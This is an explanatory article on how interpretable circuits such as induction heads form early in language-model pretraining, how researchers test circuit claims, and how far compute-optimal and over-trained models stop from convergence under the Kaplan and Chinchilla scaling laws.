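# Internal mechanisms that form early in language model training, and whether short training limits them

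## Pretraining, stopping points and internal mechanisms

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It acquires most of its knowledge of language in pretraining, the first phase of training, when a program feeds it a very large body of text and adjusts its weights (or parameters), the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Developers usually end this phase while the predictions are still improving. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a fixed amount of computation produces the lowest error when developers train a large network and stop "significantly short of convergence". Convergence here is the point at which further training on unlimited fresh data would no longer noticeably lower the network's error.

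Researchers have found identifiable algorithms even in networks in that state, and some of these algorithms form very early in training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked three models with about one billion active parameters each and found that two basic mechanisms for using earlier text formed in the first 0.3 to 2.1 per cent of training.

This raises two questions. The first is whether capable mechanisms in general form before training stops, or only the simplest ones. The second, which concerns AI risk, is whether stopping early prevents a network from becoming a coherent goal-directed agent, meaning a system that consistently, across situations, chooses actions by their expected effect on a stable objective.

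### What happens in a training run

Before a model sees any text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their main corpus averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. At every position, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then calculates a penalty of −ln p, in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. If the model gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability, the penalty would be 10.8. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens.

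The program processes the text in blocks called batches. After each batch, it uses the loss on that batch to compute whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would reduce the loss, and then it shifts all the weights slightly. Each such change is an update, which many papers call a step.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Pythia models, an open set built for research on training. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so each update uses 2,097,152 tokens. Every run lasts 143,000 updates, or just under 300 billion tokens. The standard Pythia corpus, an English-language collection called the Pile, has 334 billion tokens, so runs on it end after about nine tenths of an epoch (one full pass over the training data).

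During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at given moments. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can test it or examine its internal mechanisms exactly as they would the finished model.

### Attention heads and circuits

The models discussed here are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that successive layers read from and add to. The layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately.

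A head does this in two stages. It first compares the current position with itself and every earlier position, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then combines the content of those positions in proportion to the weights, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The two stages use separate parameters, so researchers can study which positions a head attends to separately from what it copies. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

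A circuit is a small set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example. It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", and the model gives it a higher probability than "John" in 99.3 per cent of cases. The circuit has 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer attention at the end of the sentence away from "John". A last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it into the prediction. The heads that detect the repetition include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and, in their usual role, promote the token that followed it.

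### How researchers test a circuit claim

A plausible account of what some heads attend to is weak evidence of how a network reaches its answer, because the network may compute things that never affect that answer. Researchers usually test a component by ablation, which means removing its contribution, letting the rest of the network run as before, and measuring how much worse the network performs. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, probably because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant. They instead replaced the output with its mean over a set of similar sentences, which removes the information that varies between sentences and keeps the rest.

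Activation patching is a more targeted method, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a step-by-step recipe for it. The researcher takes two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the sentence above and a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the second prompt, saves the output of one head, and pastes that output in while running the model on the first prompt. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the head was necessary for it. Pasting in the opposite direction tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads could do a job alone, corrupting one of them changes nothing, even though both belong to the mechanism.

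When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, performance fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which such backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, which would still leave a visible effect. If ablating a component does no harm, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model wasn't using it.

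Researchers can also test the circuit as a whole by disabling everything outside it except the MLPs. The 26 heads of the name circuit then reproduce 87 per cent of the full model's margin between the two names. But a deliberate search found subsets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the description of the circuit is incomplete. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) automated the search for circuits and accepted the smallest one that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

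Results from automated searches need more caution than work on individual heads. Removing any set of components costs a network some capacity, so a fair test compares the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and kind. Li and Subramani (2026) ran this test on six tasks in five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, and most circuits of heads and MLP blocks passed. They then measured the damage to each task from removing other tasks' circuits. Under one search method, removing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than removing a different task's circuit did on average. Under another method, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of the overlap between circuits was in MLP blocks that every task uses. A list of important components is therefore poor evidence for an algorithm specific to one task. The claims about particular heads have stronger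 support because they also rest on what each head attends to and writes.

### Following a circuit through training

To find when a mechanism forms, researchers repeat these tests on successive checkpoints. They usually use Pythia, a set of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues trained each size once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, with one from before training, ten at updates that double from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 updates.

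Because the order of the data is public, an experimenter can also alter part of the training text and retrain. The Pythia team made most pronouns feminine in the last 7 per cent of training, and also in the last 21 per cent, and measures of gender bias fell. In another study, they found that in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occur in the training data only after about 65,000 updates, 45 per cent of the way through training.

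Looking only at the finished model can be misleading. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a period in training when models do worse than chance at choosing between two names. By then, the network already copies the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, but the computation that later suppresses it is still weak. The final model would not show that copying developed first.

Pythia has limits as a tool for studying early training. Tigges and colleagues put the formation of induction heads at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, and only two Pythia checkpoints, at 1,000 and 2,000 updates, fall in that window. A change that looks sudden there may partly reflect the gap between checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues also point out that circuits from very early checkpoints are hard to interpret, because a model that cannot yet do a task has no working circuit for it. The Pythia models are also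 small, and their training runs are short by present standards. On a test of retrieving labels from the prompt, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that Pythia-1.4B performed at chance at all six checkpoints examined. In OLMo-2, a newer open family, the 7-billion-parameter model managed the hardest part of the test by 630 billion tokens, more than twice the length of a Pythia run. The 1-billion-parameter model never did, even after 4 trillion tokens, so length of training was not the only obstacle.

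Later studies increasingly use such newer families. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 models with up to 13 billion parameters. However, the newer families can have fewer checkpoints from early training. According to Xu, the first public checkpoint comes at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and at 20 billion for OLMoE, a related model that uses only part of its network for each token. Pythia remains better suited to studying the very start of training.

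### What "short training" can mean

People who call pretraining short may have any of three quantities in mind, and these can move independently.

The most familiar measure of training length is the number of passes over the data, by which a run of nine tenths of an epoch is very short. This number reflects how much text the developers had more than how much the model learned. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on repeated data and found that a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. On those figures, a model trained on 150 billion tokens twice should end up close to one trained on 300 billion once. Repeated tokens lose value with further passes. Their average value fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five epochs with up to about 20 training tokens per parameter, and after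 about ten epochs with 300 tokens per parameter.

Distance from convergence is how far the loss at the end of training lies above the loss the same model would eventually reach. Nobody can observe that eventual loss, so researchers estimate it by extending a fitted curve. Kaplan and colleagues put the gap at about 10 per cent for the most efficient use of computation. On their curve, halving the remaining gap takes about two and a half times as many updates, so a model can be some way from convergence even after an enormous amount of training. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so researchers cannot tell from the gap which abilities are unfinished. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss may hide qualitative changes in capability.

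Then there is the absolute number of updates, which depends on the batch size as well as on the amount of text.

| Training run | Updates | Tokens processed | Tokens per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual setting of Kaplan and colleagues | 250,000 | 131 billion | 0.5 million |
| Pythia, all sizes | 143,000 | 300 billion | 2.1 million |
| OLMo 1B | 1,454,000 | 3,048 billion | 2.1 million |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 1,223,842 | 5,117 billion | 4.2 million |

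Kaplan and colleagues trained their models for more updates than Pythia but on less than half the tokens. Their corpus had only about 23 billion tokens, so each run went through it nearly six times. Pythia's batches are four to eight times larger than was customary for models under a billion parameters. With customary batches, the same 300 billion tokens would have taken between about 570,000 and 1.1 million updates. Biderman and colleagues still found that the Pythia models performed about as well as others of the same size.

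Whether mechanisms have time to form depends on the absolute amount of training and hardly at all on the number of passes over the data. An induction head that appears after a few billion tokens has formed long before a Pythia run finishes its first pass. It is less clear whether the amount of training should be measured in tokens or updates, and the Pythia suite cannot separate the two because every model uses the same batch size. The claim that short training prevents goals from forming is harder to pin down because it can mean two things. One is that training has too little time to build an agent, which concerns the number of updates. The other is that training stops before the lowest-loss solutions have displaced the rest. This concerns the distance from convergence, so a very large number of updates would not by itself refute it.

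## How far from convergence compute-optimal training stops

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. The total is therefore roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the size of a model means halving the number of tokens it is trained on.

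Stopping training before convergence is often a better use of computation. As a small model approaches the lowest loss that a network of its size can reach, each additional billion tokens helps less, and the same computation would achieve more in a larger network that is still improving quickly. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, describe the general rule of stopping or redirecting computation once the marginal gain falls below a threshold that depends on the budget. Compute-optimal training applies that rule to the choice between parameters and tokens.

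### The convergence factor

The 10 per cent gap that Kaplan and colleagues recommended follows from the formula they fitted to the loss of a model with N parameters after S updates:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S)^α_S

where N_c and S_c are fitted constants, α_N is about 0.076 and α_S about 0.76. The term with N is the loss that a model of that size would reach with unlimited training. The term with S is the excess that remains after S updates, and it shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

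At the best split of a budget, shifting a little computation from updates to parameters changes nothing. One per cent more parameters lowers the size term by 0.076 per cent of its value, and one per cent fewer updates raises the training term by 0.76 per cent of its value. The two effects cancel when the training term is a tenth of the size term. In the notation of the paper's appendix,

L(N, C) = (1 + f) · L(N, ∞), with f = α_N/α_S ≈ 10 per cent

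where C is the computation used and L(N, ∞) is the loss of the same model at convergence. The convergence factor f is thus the percentage by which the final loss exceeds the converged loss. On this formula it is the same for every budget.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers at the time usually trained a model until its loss was about 2 per cent above its converged value. They calculated that a run stopped at 10 per cent above reaches the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 per cent less computation. The saving is large because loss falls slowly near the end of training. On their curve, a single model needs about eight times as many updates to reach 2 per cent above its converged loss as it needs to reach 10 per cent.

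However, models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size need only 20 per cent more computation to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues noted that a smaller model may be better for a developer who also has to pay to run it.

In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in a different kind of language model, RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words. They trained versions with between 3 and 24 layers. On the same hardware, larger versions reached a given error in less time, even though each of their updates took longer. But the advantage of size had a limit in a parallel experiment on translation, where the largest model improved more slowly per hour than the second largest.

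Li and colleagues also tested whether stopping far from convergence is harmful in itself. They stopped models of different sizes at the same loss, so the larger ones had trained for less time. They then trained each model further on two labelled tasks, classifying sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another. All the models reached similar accuracy, with the larger ones usually slightly ahead. The loss a model has reached may therefore matter more than how far it is from convergence, although two classification tasks are a narrow test.

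### The Chinchilla correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind agreed with Kaplan and colleagues that developers with a fixed amount of computation should not train large models to their lowest possible loss, but disagreed about how early to stop. Given ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion, by a factor of about 3.2. They based this on more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

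Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and much of the final improvement depends on that. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and took the losses of shorter runs from partway through longer ones, when the rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Research on checkpoints calls for the same caution, because a model saved early in a long run will usually have a higher loss than one whose schedule ended at that point.

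To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had earlier used the same amount of computation to train Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. Hoffmann and colleagues called models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter "significantly undertrained". OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter.

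### The loss that unlimited data would remove

Their paper also provides a way to calculate how far Chinchilla itself was from convergence. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. B/D^β is the extra loss due to a limited number of updates on a limited sample of text. This last term would vanish with unlimited fresh data, so its size is the distance from convergence.

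The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 1.4 trillion tokens, D^β is about 2,517, so the data term is 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163 nats. The size term for 70 billion parameters is 0.083. Adding E to these gives a predicted loss of 1.94, about 9 per cent above the 1.77 that the same model would reach at convergence. At the predicted loss, the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 14.4 per cent, which unlimited training would raise to 17.0 per cent.

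Those constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original figures and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, D^β is about 27,700 and the data term is 0.075 nats, which puts the loss 4 per cent above its converged value of 1.90.

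The original fit had two errors. The published β was rounded from 0.2849, and the fitting program stopped before it found the best constants, as the original authors later confirmed. Rounding accounts for the smaller part of the difference, since the unrounded constants still give 0.142 nats. The original constants also imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the new fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 20, in agreement with the other two methods in the original paper.

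Even the corrected figure is rough, because the standard error on B is 1,293, more than half its value. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits 217 of the original runs differently, and its constants give a data term of only 0.04 nats, which would put Chinchilla's loss 2 per cent above its converged value. Those runs all used less than 10^21 operations and Chinchilla used several hundred times that, so applying the fit to Chinchilla is a long extrapolation. Chinchilla plausibly stopped 2 to 9 per cent above its converged loss, probably nearer the lower end.

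The same formula gives a rough comparison with other models:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Gap with original constants | Gap with re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 0.25 nats (14%) | 0.13 nats (7%) |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.16 nats (9%) | 0.08 nats (4%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 1,900 | 0.08 nats (4%) | 0.03 nats (2%) |
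| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | 3.0 trillion | 3,000 | 0.13 nats (6%) | 0.06 nats (3%) |

The figures for OLMo 1B and Meta's Llama 3 8B are the least certain, because both models were trained on far more than the 500 billion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, and on different text.

Kaplan and colleagues expected the same 10 per cent gap at every scale, but under this formula the gap shrinks as compute budgets grow. With the re-fitted constants, a compute-optimal model with 400 million parameters and 8 billion tokens would stop 22 per cent above its converged loss, compared with 4 per cent for Chinchilla. Halving the gap also takes a larger increase in training, about 7 times as many tokens with the re-fitted constants and 12 times with the original ones, compared with two and a half times as many updates on the older curve.

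The gap is only 4 per cent of the loss because most of the loss is E, which no amount of training can reduce. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore distinguish irreducible loss from reducible loss. On the re-fitted constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157 nats, and unfinished training accounts for almost half of it. At the best split of a compute budget, α times the size term equals β times the data term. The two exponents are nearly equal, so the two terms are too, and each makes up about half of the reducible loss.

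Small remaining differences in loss can also matter in practice. When Henighan and colleagues adapted image-generating models to classify photographs, larger models kept doing better even after the loss on generating images had almost reached its floor. They suggested that much of the meaningful information may lie in the "last few bits". They could not check this for text because their data did not allow a useful estimate of the floor for language.

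### Over-training in current models

Kaplan and Chinchilla both describe how to train a model to a given loss with the least compute. Most developers now have a different aim and train their models for much longer. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for 257 base models whose reports state both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, called its active parameters.

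| Type of model | Median tokens per parameter | Multiple of the 20-token rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 | 340 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 | 52 |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 | about 10 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 per active parameter | 82 |

The number of training tokens per parameter has risen quickly. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, had about 290. Google's Gemma 7B had about 860 a year later, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900. OLMo 1B had about 3,000, and its OLMo-2 successor, trained on 4 trillion tokens, had about 4,000. Researchers now train experimental models for longer too. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), for example, trained 470-million-parameter models to more than four times the Chinchilla point to match modern practice.

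Developers train models past the compute-optimal point mainly to reduce the computation needed to run them afterward. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter in use, compared with six in training. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it saw in training, running it has therefore taken as much computation as training it. Llama 3 8B needed about a quarter more training computation than Chinchilla, but takes about a ninth as much to process each token. The Chinchilla formula, with either set of constants, predicts that its loss is only 0.01 to 0.05 nats higher than Chinchilla's, leaving aside differences in the data.

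*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason for over-training. Some systems produce many answers to each question to improve the chance that one is right. A smaller model can make more attempts for the same money, so over-training becomes the efficient choice if developers count the computation for training and repeated sampling together. The paper's figures for Llama 2 and Gemma are tokens per parameter, although it describes them as multiples of the recommended ratio. Dividing them by the recommended 20 tokens per parameter gives multiples of about 14 for Llama 2 7B and 43 for Gemma 7B.

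The rule of 20 is approximate. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that it came from a particular model family, tokenizer and data mix, and that the best ratio for newer models may differ. Besiroglu and colleagues mention earlier work in which higher-quality data favoured fewer tokens per parameter. Such corrections would hardly change the conclusion for a model trained at 50 times the recommended ratio.

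### From one epoch to several

Training on each text only once is a fairly recent practice. When Komatsuzaki argued for it in *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019), developers commonly repeated their data dozens of times. The first GPT model went through its data 100 times, and Google's BERT 40 times.

Komatsuzaki trained a 45-million-parameter model in two ways, with the same number of updates. One run made ten passes over 45 million tokens, and the other made a single pass over 450 million. The single-pass run needed 20,000 updates to match the best loss that the ten-pass run reached in 65,000, a speedup of 3.3 times. For a smaller model, with 18 million parameters, the speedup was 1.9 times.

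In a single pass, every batch is new to the model, so it cannot lower its loss just by memorising particular passages, and its loss on the training text is practically the same as its loss on unseen text. Komatsuzaki found no overfitting in single-pass training, and found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to discourage memorisation, only slowed learning. Komatsuzaki recommended about five tokens per parameter, a quarter of the later Chinchilla figure.

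The older multi-pass models were trained for a long time relative to their size. By Komatsuzaki's estimates, BERT processed about 340 tokens per parameter and GPT-2 at least 106, counting repeated text. Both figures are well above the compute-optimal ratio of 20, at which Chinchilla was trained. Very short training, as with GPT-3 and Gopher, was limited to a few years around 2020, when developers used most of their extra computation to make models larger.

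Even then, "one epoch" was only an average across sources. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and 1.24 through the main web collection, but only about a fifth of the news articles and an eighth of the computer code. Repeating the best sources has since become common because good text is running short, and according to Huang and colleagues, developers now often train on them for several epochs.

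They tested the effect on models with 60 to 778 million parameters. The loss on unseen text kept falling through four epochs at every size, even when unique data was scarcest. For a 134-million-parameter model, four epochs were as useful as 3.0 to 3.9 epochs of fresh text. This fits Chai and Xiong's finding that a second pass is nearly as useful as new data. Repetition also doesn't explain today's high ratios of tokens to parameters. If the median dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters had repeated all its text four times, it would still have seen 260 different tokens per parameter, 13 times the Chinchilla ratio.

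### Which models are still under-trained

Hoffmann and colleagues call a model under-trained if it is too large for the number of tokens it was trained on. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG are all under-trained in this sense. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, has 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens. The typical model in every group that Huang and colleagues counted is not under-trained. Their data leave out developers who do not publish both parameter and token counts, so they cannot show whether the largest commercial models are under-trained.

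The largest Pythia model was trained on about 25 tokens per parameter, close to the compute-optimal ratio, and the smallest on more than 4,000.

People also use "under-trained" more loosely, for any model whose loss would fall further with more fresh text. Nearly every language model is still under-trained in this sense, but often only slightly. A 70-billion-parameter model at today's median of 210 tokens per parameter trains on nearly 15 trillion tokens. With the re-fitted constants, the Chinchilla formula puts its loss 0.03 nats above the converged value, less than half of Chinchilla's own gap. With the original constants, the difference is 0.08 nats, about half of Chinchilla's gap.

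For small models the formula probably overstates what is left, because it treats extra text as equally useful to small and large networks. Huang and colleagues found that adding the size and data terms in this way left errors about three times larger than a formula in which the scarcer resource dominates. With OLMo 1B's figures, their formula gives a gap of about 0.03 nats, or 1.4 per cent. Although OLMo 1B is somewhat beyond the 1,600 tokens per parameter that they tested, this suggests that it is limited almost entirely by its size, and that it finished closer to convergence than the 2 per cent gap that Kaplan and colleagues took as the usual practice before compute-optimal training.

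Over-training also changes what it means for a mechanism to form "early". A compute-optimal run for a model of OLMo 1B's size would last about 20 billion tokens, or 0.7 per cent of OLMo 1B's actual run. A circuit that appears after 9 billion tokens forms 0.3 per cent of the way through the actual run, but would be almost halfway through a compute-optimal one.

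## How induction heads work and when they form

The best-studied mechanism that forms early in training is the induction head. When token A is followed by token B in a text and A later appears again, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. For example, if a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again some paragraphs later, the model can predict "Dursley" by finding the earlier "Mrs" and repeating what followed it, even if the name never appeared in its training data.

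### The two-step circuit

An attention head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position and compares it with a key computed at each position it can attend to. The more closely a position's key matches the query, the more attention the head gives that position.

To complete A B … A, a head at the second A has to attend to B on the grounds that A came before it. But the numbers that represent B when it enters the network carry no information about its neighbours. Two heads in different layers solve this together:

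1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of B now carries a mark meaning "preceded by A".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, the second A, and its keys from the marks left by the first head. The key at B matches, so the head attends to B.
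3. The induction head copies the identity of B into the residual stream at the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) summarise in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* how their team at Anthropic read this circuit directly from the weights of a small two-layer model. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot implement the circuit, because it has no head in an earlier layer to mark B.

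GPT-2 seems to have a second version of the induction mechanism, in which the earlier head attends from the second A back to the first and copies its position. The later head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

In both versions the rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. A model that memorised pairs would need up to 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the entries would still not indicate which pair matters in a particular text.

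### How researchers score an induction head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which they test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means the head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The second is copying, which means the head's output raises the probability of the token it attends to. Grammar and memorised associations cannot help with random text, so a head that does well must be using the repetition.

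The prefix-matching score measures the first property. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use a random sequence of n = 50 tokens, repeat it once, and compute

score = (1/n) · Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n

where a(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head at position i gives to position j. At position 51, for instance, the first token comes up again, and the score counts the attention to position 2. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1, and one that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

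Because a high score shows where a head attends but not what it contributes, Aoyama and colleagues also measured how much each head's output favours the correct token and how often the whole model predicts that token.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed one training run for each of 34 transformers. Most were small, with one to six layers, and about half of the basic set had no MLPs. Six larger models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters.

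They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, which is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there for the rest of the run. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 50 per cent higher at the 500th position than at the 50th, compared with 16 per cent higher for a difference of 0.15 nats.

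Induction heads formed in the same window. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose abruptly, and a small bump appeared in the loss curve, the only place in training where the curve was not convex. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change, a short period of training when an ability and its mechanism appear much faster than before or after. The one-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump in their loss curves, and gained little in-context learning by this measure.

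Predictions for individual tokens changed as one would expect if the models had begun to copy earlier text. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name recurred. It became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The coincidence in time could have some other cause, such as the training data or a scheduled change in the training settings. Olsson and colleagues trained some small models on books alone, and the phase change still occurred. They also checked the training schedule. In the small models, the learning rate rose to its full value over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the phase change came at about 1 to 3 billion. But the one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no bump in the loss, so the schedule cannot explain the change by itself.

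The token-loss difference after the phase change was nearly the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models may still use context better, because they predict more accurately at every position and gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts. The token-loss difference is therefore useful for dating the phase change but poor at detecting later improvement. It also differs from few-shot accuracy, which later work attributes mainly to function vector heads.

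### Testing whether induction heads cause the improvement

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that the circuit was easier to build. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. If s is low, the key at B mostly represents A, so a single head can find B without help from an earlier layer. With this change, the improvement in in-context learning appeared in one-layer models and appeared sooner in two-layer models, as expected if induction heads drive it.

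In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why the smeared-key experiment gives stronger causal evidence than ablation. Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, but not that the ability developed because the head formed. The smeared-key experiment changes how easily the circuit can form and then tracks when the ability appears. It is not decisive, since access to the previous token's key might help other mechanisms too.

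Ablation gave the clearest results in small models without MLPs, where, from the start of the phase change to the end of training, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues considered the same evidence only suggestive in small models with MLPs. Oddly, removing most other heads increased the token-loss difference. They attribute this to the damage making ordinary prediction worse, which left more room for context to improve it.

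### Why the evidence was weaker for large models

The larger models had no ablations. A full set requires testing every head separately at every checkpoint, each on 10,000 examples, and a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 21 times the computation. The smeared-key experiment covered only one- and two-layer models. The larger models also had 14 or 15 checkpoints each, compared with 200 for the small ones.

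The remaining evidence for large models was mostly correlational. They went through the same phase change at about the same time, with similar changes in their predictions. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong in small attention-only models and medium in large models. Their main alternative explanation was that other pairs of cooperating heads might form in the same window. A large model has more heads and could therefore form more of these pairs, which together could matter more than induction heads. They also thought their evidence was stronger for the time of the phase change than for the end of training, because the mechanism could change while the token-loss difference stayed constant.

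Some induction heads in large models can do more than copy. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also helped translate between English, French and German. It had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, which is consistent with the head finding the matching word and later layers converting it. Another head was tested on lines of invented text. Each line followed one of four templates, such as a month and an animal, and each template had a number as its label. The head placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same template, often ignoring lines that merely shared a word. These are selected examples, so they show that induction heads can support more abstract matching, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

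Olsson and colleagues also mention the concern that in-context learning might come from mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network runs its own optimisation process. They saw no evidence of this, but none of their experiments was designed to look for it.

### A law for the onset

Olsson and colleagues left open what determines when induction heads form, since their small models all used the same batch size and context length. Aoyama and colleagues varied both, training models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, with batches of 4 to 512 sequences and up to 2,048 tokens per sequence. They also included six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

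To date the onset, they fitted three straight segments to each model's curve of prefix-matching scores: a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. The onset is the bend where the rise begins. Across 35 models, the number of training tokens at that point followed

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the context length, the number of tokens per sequence. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, it explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation, depending on which models they held out.

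Neither tokens nor updates alone are enough to measure how much training induction heads need to form. By the exponents, doubling the batch size means they form after 55 per cent more tokens but 23 per cent fewer updates. The larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of how to change the weights, so each update achieves more, though less than twice as much.

With 16 sequences of 64 tokens per batch, induction heads began to form after about 20,000 updates, or 21 million tokens. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, they began to form after only about 800 updates, but those updates used 430 million tokens. The results were similar across three random seeds.

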